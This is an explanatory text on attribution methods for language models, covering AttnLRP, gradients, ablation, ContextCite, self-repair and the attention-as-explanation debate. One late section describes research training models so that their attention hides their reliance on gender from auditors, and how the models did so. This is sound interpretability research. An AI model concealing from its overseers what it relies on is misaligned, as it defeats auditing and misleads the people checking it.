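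These shares become unstable when large contributions cancel. If the sum is 5 − 4.9, the shares are 50 and −49 times the relevance. LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to limit this, but transformers also contain operations that are not sums at all. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for them:

- When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, each gets half of the relevance.
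- Relevance passes back through softmax according to its gradients, and a leftover term absorbs some of it.
- Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before most blocks. AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as fixed and passes all the relevance through.

The rule for rescaling addresses a weakness of gradient times input. Doubling every entry before the rescaling barely changes the result, so gradient times input across this step is nearly zero. AttnLRP is otherwise similar to gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to forecasting models, writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

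Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama-2-7B by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two results. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. In a question-answering test on the larger model Mixtral 8x7B, the token AttnLRP ranked highest was in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 68% for integrated gradients. Achtibat and colleagues concede that this test assumes the model relied only on the marked answer, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

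However, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later showed in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer writes a calculation. In their example, a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24 whether it multiplies 2 and 3 first or 3 and 4 first, but the rule that splits relevance in half gives different scores in the two cases. The table adds the other methods, with zero as the baseline.

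| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| AttnLRP rule, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP rule, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero reduces the output from 24 to zero, so leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24. A complete method cannot do that, because its scores must add up to 24. The example shows a flaw in the rule but not how much it distorts real scores, because softmax prevents a programmer from regrouping the multiplications this way in an ordinary transformer.

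You et al. also compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT models that classified film reviews. On single sentences, the average Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order, was −0.05 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for AttnLRP. An older method, CP-LRP, reached 0.52. It avoids the softmax rule by treating attention weights as fixed and sending all the relevance through the value vectors. On longer reviews, CP-LRP's advantage over AttnLRP nearly disappeared (0.26 versus 0.25).

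This doesn't contradict the results on Llama-2-7B, because the tests measure different things. When You et al. removed tokens cumulatively from the longer reviews, AttnLRP scored 6.36 and the leave-one-out ranking itself only 3.14. If two words carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer. A ranking that predicts the effect of removing many words well can therefore be poor at predicting the effect of removing one.

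AttnLRP's softmax rule does not preserve total relevance, although descriptions of LRP often stress that the method does. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, makes this claim when it adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that handle images and text. *HiLRP* (2026) measured the loss in image transformers and found that AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP was still better at locating the relevant part of the image in one of the models. Its scores may be useful for ranking, but an analyst should not read them as shares of the logit.

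Results for CP-LRP also depend on the software. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied the LRP rules only inside attention and left out the feed-forward blocks. The language models in these comparisons all date from 2023 or earlier, so the differences between methods may be larger or smaller in current models.

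### Agreement among gradient methods

Similar rankings from several gradient methods do not prove that the rankings are correct. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such rankings inside GPT-2 Small, using internal features instead of input tokens. They trained a small classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from these features, and scored the features with integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP. Then they altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

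The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The methods also did not reliably predict whether a feature would push the output towards "wonderful" or "awful". Part of the gap may come from the design, since the scores explain the classifier while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. But the result still shows why agreement among related methods is weak evidence, since they rely on similar information and can share the same errors.

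Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the methods picked out the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. Gradient scores describe the text that is present and may give little sign of what a missing word would have done.

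## What ablation measures

To find out what a model would do without a word, an experimenter can use leave-one-out, which removes each token in turn and runs the model again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score as

score of token i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without token i)

Here x is the full input, y is the model's original output, and f is the probability the model assigns to y. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.95 with "Darwin" in the passage and 0.90 without it, "Darwin" scores 0.05. A negative score means that the removal made the original output more likely.

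Ablating each token separately takes n extra runs for an input of n tokens, so researchers often use approximations. Feng and colleagues mostly used gradient times input. For long documents, *AttriBoT* (2024) describes using a smaller model to discard most of the text before the full model tests the rest, which is faster but somewhat less accurate.

To apply the formula, a researcher must choose how to remove a token, how much text to remove at once, and how to measure the output. Different choices can produce different rankings.

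### Ways of taking a word out

Deleting a word moves every later word up and may make the sentence ungrammatical. It also shortens the text, and length can itself be informative, so Madsen and colleagues used a mask token instead. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compare deletion and masking with setting the embedding to zero, hiding the position from the attention heads, and averaging over possible substitutes.

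An experimenter can also substitute a single plausible word. If "Lyell" replaces "Darwin", the passage names Charles Lyell as the book's author, and the model may repeat the error. The probability of "Darwin" would then fall sharply, partly because "Lyell" added false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of the original information "deletion" and the effect of misleading new information "spoofing". They write about components inside a network, but the distinction applies equally to words.

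Averaging over substitutes reduces the influence of any one replacement:

score = f(y | x) − sum over words w of p(w | rest of the text) × f(y | x with w in place of token i)

However, a language model can often predict the missing word from the rest of the sentence. If it fills the gap in "Charles ___ published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" with "Darwin" 98% of the time, the score of "Darwin" cannot exceed 0.02, even if replacing it with any other word would make the right answer impossible. The average measures how much a word adds to its surroundings, and a predictable word adds very little.

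Removing more text at once avoids leaving half a name behind, but it can change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence changes the referent of "He" from Charlie to John.

### What to measure in the output

A token's raw logit can fall without any change in its probability, so some researchers first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Probability, log probability and log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) rise and fall together, so they rank single removals for one answer in the same order.

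The choice between probability and log-odds matters more when an experimenter compares different answers or adds effects together. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is smaller than a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 in probability (0.009 against 0.1) but larger in log-odds (2.31 against 0.41).

A third option is to check whether the answer itself changes, as Zhou and colleagues do with their four new samples. The result is easy to compare with a self-report such as "RELIED ON: none", but it misses any influence too weak to change the answer.

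The words the model has already generated also count as input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the experimenter keeps the first sentence fixed while testing the second, removing the birth year from the source text may have no effect, because the model can still calculate the age from the first sentence. The same thing happens when "Charles" stays in place while the model predicts "Darwin".

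### Redundancy and Shapley values

Leave-one-out ablation fails when a text repeats itself. Suppose a passage states twice who wrote an obscure parish history, and the model could not have learned the author's name in training. The probability of the right name is 1 if at least one of the two sentences is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so each scores 0. Removing both lowers the probability from 1 to 0, which shows that the model used the passage even though the two scores suggest it did not.

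The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also considers what each sentence does when others are missing. It adds the sentences to the text one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [f(i and everything before it) − f(everything before it)]

Two copies can be added in two orders. A copy raises the probability from 0 to 1 when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0) / 2, or one half. The two values add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both copies.

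This half is an average over different versions of the text. It does not mean that removing one copy would halve the probability, or that the model took half of the name from each sentence. The heads that supplied the name may have copied it from only one of the sentences.

The average can also hide how the sentences work together. Suppose instead that one sentence says the vicar wrote the history and the other gives the vicar's name, so that the model needs both:

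| | Two copies of the fact | Two parts of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Probability with only one sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with both sentences | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although the model behaves quite differently. Keeping one sentence and removing the other distinguishes the two cases. Hase and colleagues use a test of this kind, called sufficiency, which measures how much confidence the model loses when only the supposedly important words remain.

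Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute because the number of subsets doubles with every added sentence. A text of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets.

### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates the effects of removal from a small random sample of subsets. For each run, it keeps or removes every sentence with equal probability and records the log-odds of the model's original response. It then fits a linear model to the results:

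predicted log-odds = constant + sum over sentences of (weight × 1 if the sentence is present, 0 if not)

The weight of each sentence is its score. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits the data because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a response usually depends on only a few sentences, even in a long text. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica. The number of runs needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the length of the text.

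The ContextCite paper reports tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that required several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out at finding text whose removal made the response less likely. Leave-one-out is by definition the best way to find the single most influential sentence, but it is less informative about the effect of removing several together. ContextCite also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in a text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

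These tests use ablation as the standard of comparison, as did the tests of AT2, another linear proxy from Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They show that a simple sum often predicts the effect of removing sentences. It was less accurate for single words, perhaps because words depend more on one another.

Repetition remains a problem for ContextCite. If any one copy of a fact guarantees the answer, an ordinary linear fit to the probabilities gives each of two copies a weight of 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. With five copies, each weight falls to 1/16 because a random half of the text nearly always contains another copy, while the Shapley value is 1/5. LASSO's penalty may then reduce the weight to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear model to fail when many sentences carry the same information, and suggest checking its predictions against a few ablations left out of the fit.

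ContextCite, like the test that Zhou and colleagues use, gives a sentence a low score if the model would have given the same answer without that sentence, even if the sentence supports the answer.

### Ablation inside the network

An experimenter can also keep the text the same and change activations inside the network, such as the output of one attention head. This tests whether the answer depends on that head, whatever information the head carries. Removing "Darwin" from the input tests whether the answer depends on that word, through any part of the network. A head that attends to "Darwin" may be essential to the answer for some other reason, so ablating the head doesn't show whether the answer depends on the word.

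Activation patching replaces numbers from one run with numbers from another. For example, the experimenter could

- run the model on a passage that names Alfred Wallace as the author, and save the output of one head;
- run it on the Darwin passage, but insert the saved output in place of the head's own;
- measure the change in the logit of "Charles" minus the logit of "Alfred".

If the difference falls, the head's output carried something that distinguished the two passages and affected the answer. The passages should be identical except for the name, or the swap will introduce other differences.

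Experimenters can instead replace the output with zeros, its average over many texts (mean ablation), or the output from an unrelated text (resample ablation). The choice of replacement affects the result as much as it does with words.

### Self-repair

Because a model's logits are a sum, researchers can calculate how much a head or layer adds directly to the logit of the predicted token, which is called its direct effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a component often reduced the logit by much less than its direct effect. The reduction would be expected to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose whatever they would have taken from the component.

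McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. In one example, layer 20 took over much of layer 18's role after they ablated layer 18. Some later feed-forward blocks, which normally push down the most likely token, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

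Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text and measured the compensation as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found it in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, no fixed correction can recover the head's original contribution from the ablation result.

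Part of the compensation comes from rescaling, without another head or block taking over. A transformer rescales the residual stream before it calculates the logits. Removing a head's output often makes the stream shorter, so rescaling magnifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. When they altered one layer's contribution,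 the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction. Some of what looks like repair after an ablation may therefore be an ordinary correction that weakened because there was less to correct.

Removing a sentence from the input gives the model a different text to process and does not interrupt a computation in this way. But if the model can still get the answer from another sentence or from what it learned during training, the measured effect will again be small.

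### Choosing the replacement value

Replacing a head's output with zeros can do more than remove information. Later layers may never have seen a zero there during training, and may respond badly to it. To reduce this spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

best constant = the value a that minimises the average loss over many inputs when the component always outputs a

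The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so if another method that also ignores the input does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. In practice, the search for the constant uses gradient descent.

One test used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods apparently came from the values they substituted for the component's output.

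One study compared each ablation method's ranking of components with a ranking from matched sentences that differed only in their names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This supports using optimal ablation when no matched text is available, although the matched sentences are not a perfect standard.

Optimal ablation assigns zero importance to a component that gives the same output for every input, because replacing its output with that constant changes nothing. Yet the model might fail completely if the component gave no output at all. An experimenter can therefore ignore such a component when tracing where information about the input travels, but not when studying what the model needs in order to work. Because the method finds one constant for a whole set of inputs, it is better suited to measuring a component's role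 in a task than its role in a single answer.

### What necessity leaves open

Even a large ablation effect shows only that the model needs a component, not what the component does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) distinguishes this from three other kinds of evidence: whether a simple classifier can read task information from the component, whether restoring the component's original output undoes the ablation's effect, and whether that output can carry the same computation into another prompt.

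In one experiment with questions about adding and subtracting clock times, ablating five heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. A classifier could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the most important head's original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. These results might suggest that the head supplies the information about whether to add or subtract.

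Quirke then took the head's output from an addition question and inserted it into a matching subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both questions required the same operation. The head seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 planned combinations of model and task, and did not rule out a transferable instruction elsewhere in the network. Still, the result limits what ablation can confirm about a model's self-report. If a model said it had used the word "add", this head's importance would not be enough to support the claim.

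### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to ablation is that the altered input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Models can behave strangely on such inputs. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. A question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on shrank to the single word "did". The model still picked the right phrase from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

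People could not do this, and their scores on the same kind of reading test fell from 81 to 32 when the questions were shortened in this way. Crowd workers also showed little preference between these shortened questions and ones with words removed at random.

The importance scores were unstable too. In a question about a company that won free advertising, removing one word that leave-one-out had ranked as unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. These were small models built for particular tasks, so the size of the problem may differ in current chatbots.

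A surprising score can still be correct. Removing the word "Broncos" from a question about where the team practised for the Super Bowl hardly changed the model's answer or confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the measurement. The low score shows that the model did not need the word, even though a human reader would.

Hase and colleagues point out that, for a given trained model, replacing the words causes the change in output. This is true even if, as critics suggest, the output falls because the input is unfamiliar and not because information is missing. Hase and colleagues think the problem is that the score may depend on accidents of training that people do not expect an explanation to reflect.

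Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative and never sees a mask token. Suppose it gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.90, "superb" scores 0.05. With a different random starting point, it might give the mask token 0.10, and "superb" would score 0.85. The model could have learned the same thing about "superb" in both cases.

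Natural replacements reduce this problem, but they bring back spoofing or the low scores of predictable words. Deleting whole sentences is probably safer for a chatbot than inserting mask tokens, since most texts still read normally with one sentence missing. Hase and colleagues found that some removal methods produced less unusual inputs than others, but changing the training helped much more. They trained models on both complete texts and copies with 50% to 95% of the words randomly removed. Average accuracy across six datasets fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

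Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be uncertain about shortened inputs. The shortest version of a reading question that kept the model's answer then averaged 4.97 words, up from 2.27, with no loss of accuracy. Both solutions require further training and produce a model that may behave differently from the original, so they are of little use for checking the self-reports of a model that is already deployed.

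### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced another solution, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the highest-ranked features from the data and trains a new model on what remains, so that inputs with missing parts resemble the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues based their comparison of gradient methods on ROAR.

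Redundancy can also make this test misleading. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", an attribution method might correctly report that the original model relied on "great". After the experimenter masks that word, the new model can learn to use "liked" and be just as accurate, so the method would score poorly even though its report was correct.

Madsen and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the ranking each round, so that "liked" can be removed next. They tested their method, Recursive ROAR, on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same useful information. It matched the ideal order of removal exactly, while ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of medical records with many repetitions, only the recursive version showed that gradients had found important words.

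Retraining can introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing parts. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores have a persistent bias connected with blurriness.

A more important problem for checking self-reports is that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, as *GANMEX* (2020) notes, rather than the model that made the report.

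## The dispute over whether attention is explanation

Researchers in the 2010s often illustrated a model's decision with a heatmap, a copy of the input in which darker shading marks words with larger attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that the shaded words are responsible for the output. They reasoned that, if so, attention weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently in their main models. The results started a dispute that is partly about the experiments and partly about what counts as an explanation.

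### Attention compared with gradients and leave-one-out

The models were much simpler than a chatbot. An encoder turned each word into a vector, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turned the average into an answer:

output = final layer(sum over words of attention weight × the word's vector)

Jain and Wallace's main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so the vector at one word can hold information from any other word. For comparison, they also used an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so only the attention layer combines information across words.

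Most of the tasks required a choice between two classes. Models classified the sentiment of single sentences (the SST dataset) or whole film reviews (IMDB), distinguished posts about hockey from posts about baseball (20 Newsgroups), or classified hospital records by whether they described diabetes. The other tasks were answering questions about CNN news articles or short artificial stories, and determining whether one sentence followed from another.

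For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. Their gradient score is equivalent to the absolute value of gradient times input. The table gives averages for some of the datasets, with a range where the two classes differed.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
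|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. On IMDB, nearly all the individual correlations were statistically significant, but they were weak. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention, by 0.2 or more on average.

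Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients, so the gradients include a word's effect on the output through the vectors but not through the weights. This probably doesn't explain the low correlations, because leave-one-out recalculates the weights and gave similar results.

The high correlation between attention weights and gradient scores with the averaging encoder is partly inevitable. When the weights are held fixed, a word affects the output only through its own vector, which the model multiplies by the word's weight, so the weight is a factor in the gradient score. But the correlation with leave-one-out was also about 0.375 higher with this encoder than with the BiLSTM. Much of the disagreement seems to arise when the encoder mixes words together before the attention layer.

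### Predictions that survive new weights

Jain and Wallace then changed only the weights, leaving the vectors as they were. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when one word had a very large weight. For example, the model put a large weight on "waste" in a review that called a film a "waste of time", and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning negative. Shuffling the weights typically moved that score by 0.006.

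They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they give weight to entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence came close to 0.69. In the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to words such as "was", and the score stayed at 0.01.

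One exception was hospital records in which the model had found diabetes. Changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction for these records, perhaps because a few words in such a record are decisive.

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the BiLSTM's vector at "was" can contain information about "waste", and the prediction may therefore depend on "waste" under both sets of weights. The experiment shows more clearly that the weight on a position should not be read as the weight on the word at that position.

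### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test by checking only whether the weights show which of the attention layer's own inputs mattered, regardless of which words those inputs came from. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the star ratings of reviews. After training the classifiers, they set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed.

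Most of the results Serrano and Smith discuss in detail come from models that attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. The texts usually had ten or fewer sentences. Across four datasets, in 8% to 12% of texts, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened much less often. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that any one of several sentences is often enough to recognise, say, a question about sport.

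They therefore also removed attention weights one at a time, largest first, until the decision changed. They compared this with removing weights in random order, in order of the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight.

A small example shows how the orders can differ. Suppose a classifier gives each sentence a score, adds up the scores multiplied by their weights, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero:

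| Sentence | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |

The total is 0.41, so the review counts as positive. Removing A, which has the largest weight, raises the total to 0.35 / 0.4, or about 0.88. Removing B lowers it to −0.09 / 0.75, or −0.12, which changes the decision to negative. The gradient for each weight is the sentence's score, so removing sentences in gradient order starts with B and changes the decision after one removal, while attention order takes two.

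Serrano and Smith trained 16 models with an encoder. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The attention order still often did better than a random one.

Some decisions changed only after most of the attention weights were removed, particularly in recurrent models that attended to hundreds of words at once. Decisions changed after fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. In those cases, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. This fits the high correlations Jain and Wallace found with the averaging encoder.

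### Whether swapped weights are a fair test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. Training adjusts a model's attention layer together with its encoder and final layer, but no trained model produced the weights that Jain and Wallace inserted. They also searched for these weights separately for each text, so a single model might be unable to produce them all.

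Wiegreffe and Pinter also think the search was too easy. An IMDB review averages 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many different sets of weights can give the same result. They reject the premise that an explanation must be the only possible one. In their view, attention offers one explanation of an output, and the existence of another doesn't make it false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers. One retrained the models with the same fixed attention weight on every word, to see whether the task needed attention. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. The paper dropped both datasets from its other tests, since a model's attention can hardly explain its output if the model does as well without it.

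This removes the lowest correlations for a classifier in Jain and Wallace's results, which came from 20 Newsgroups, but leaves the weak correlations on hospital records, where attention clearly helped. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, yet tau was below 0.5 on both.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight copies of each model from different random starting points. The weights hardly changed on SST but varied a great deal on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace found on those records less surprising.

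To answer their own objection, they also trained complete models to make the same predictions with different weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

Both differences are measured from the original model, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. These adversarial models reached an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, while their predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 and their F1 scores stayed close to the originals. So a single trained model can produce quite different weights across a whole dataset. On diabetes, pushing the divergence up to 0.65 reduced F1 to 0.69, but on SST it could rise above 0.6 with almost no loss of performance.

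Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than the text-by-text search suggested. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported that attempts to train such models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another did not produce different weights. Attention may be harder to change in tasks that depend on it more, or this training method may not suit those tasks.

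The remaining test used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes every word on its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained this model with weights from several sources and compared its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
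| Taken from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, which is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were usually much worse, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no guidance.

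But the adversarial weights may still describe the adversarial model accurately. Its encoder can move information about "waste" to a neighbouring position, where the attention layer collects it. A model that sees each word separately cannot use such weights, even though they correctly record what the adversarial model averaged. Weights do well on this test if they mark informative words, which makes them useful as an explanation but not necessarily faithful, a distinction drawn by Jacovi and Goldberg.

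### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor might look at attention weights to check whether a hiring model relies on gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer could defeat such a check. They trained models in the usual way but added a penalty for attending to chosen words:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention weight on the chosen words)

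With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 when those words have 99% of the attention and 0.01 when they have 1%.

For one task, they labelled biographies as female or male purely by their pronouns, so they knew which words a model needed. Without the pronouns, BERT reached only about 73% accuracy. With the pronouns and ordinary training, it reached 100%, and the pronouns received 80.8% of the attention, averaged over heads. With the penalty, their share fell below 0.001%, while accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Inspecting the heads one at a time would not have helped, because a version of the penalty aimed at the head that gave the pronouns the most attention worked just as well.

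The effect varied between models. On film reviews with an unrelated sentence added, BERT could stay accurate with its reliance on the review hidden, but a BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the simpler models got around the penalty. The BiLSTM copied information about pronouns into the vectors at other words. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time. A model with no encoder could not copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny weight passed on enough information. Kobayashi and colleagues found the reverse pattern in ordinary BERT, where large weights on punctuation multiply short vectors.

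The manipulated heatmaps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at heatmaps from models that used gender to classify people as surgeons or physicians. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's heatmaps, and none when they saw the manipulated model's. They also rated how well the heatmaps captured the reasons for the predictions, giving the manipulated ones 2.67 out of 4 and the ordinary ones 3.00. Heatmaps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored 1.00, because they usually highlighted one uninformative word. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

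These experiments show that training can produce attention weights that leave hidden what a model used. The researchers had to add a penalty to get this effect, so the results don't show that it occurs in ordinary models. Pruthi and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that any insight from the weights depends on knowing how the developer trained the model.

### How the positions divide

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature that followed. Some of it, such as Serrano and Smith's work, adds evidence against attention as explanation. Other researchers try to explain the negative results. Tutek and Šnajder, for instance, found that in recurrent classifiers all the words have roughly the same influence on the prediction, so moving weight between them makes little difference. Training each word's vector to stay closer to the word itself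 made the weights more faithful.

Other researchers think the answer depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues argue that in a classifier that reads a single text, the attention layer works like a gate on each word, and its weights are not an explanation. They found that attention mattered more in tasks with two texts, such as translation. Bibal and colleagues also identify a group that questions the methods of the debate, including Neely and colleagues, and another that tests explanations on people.

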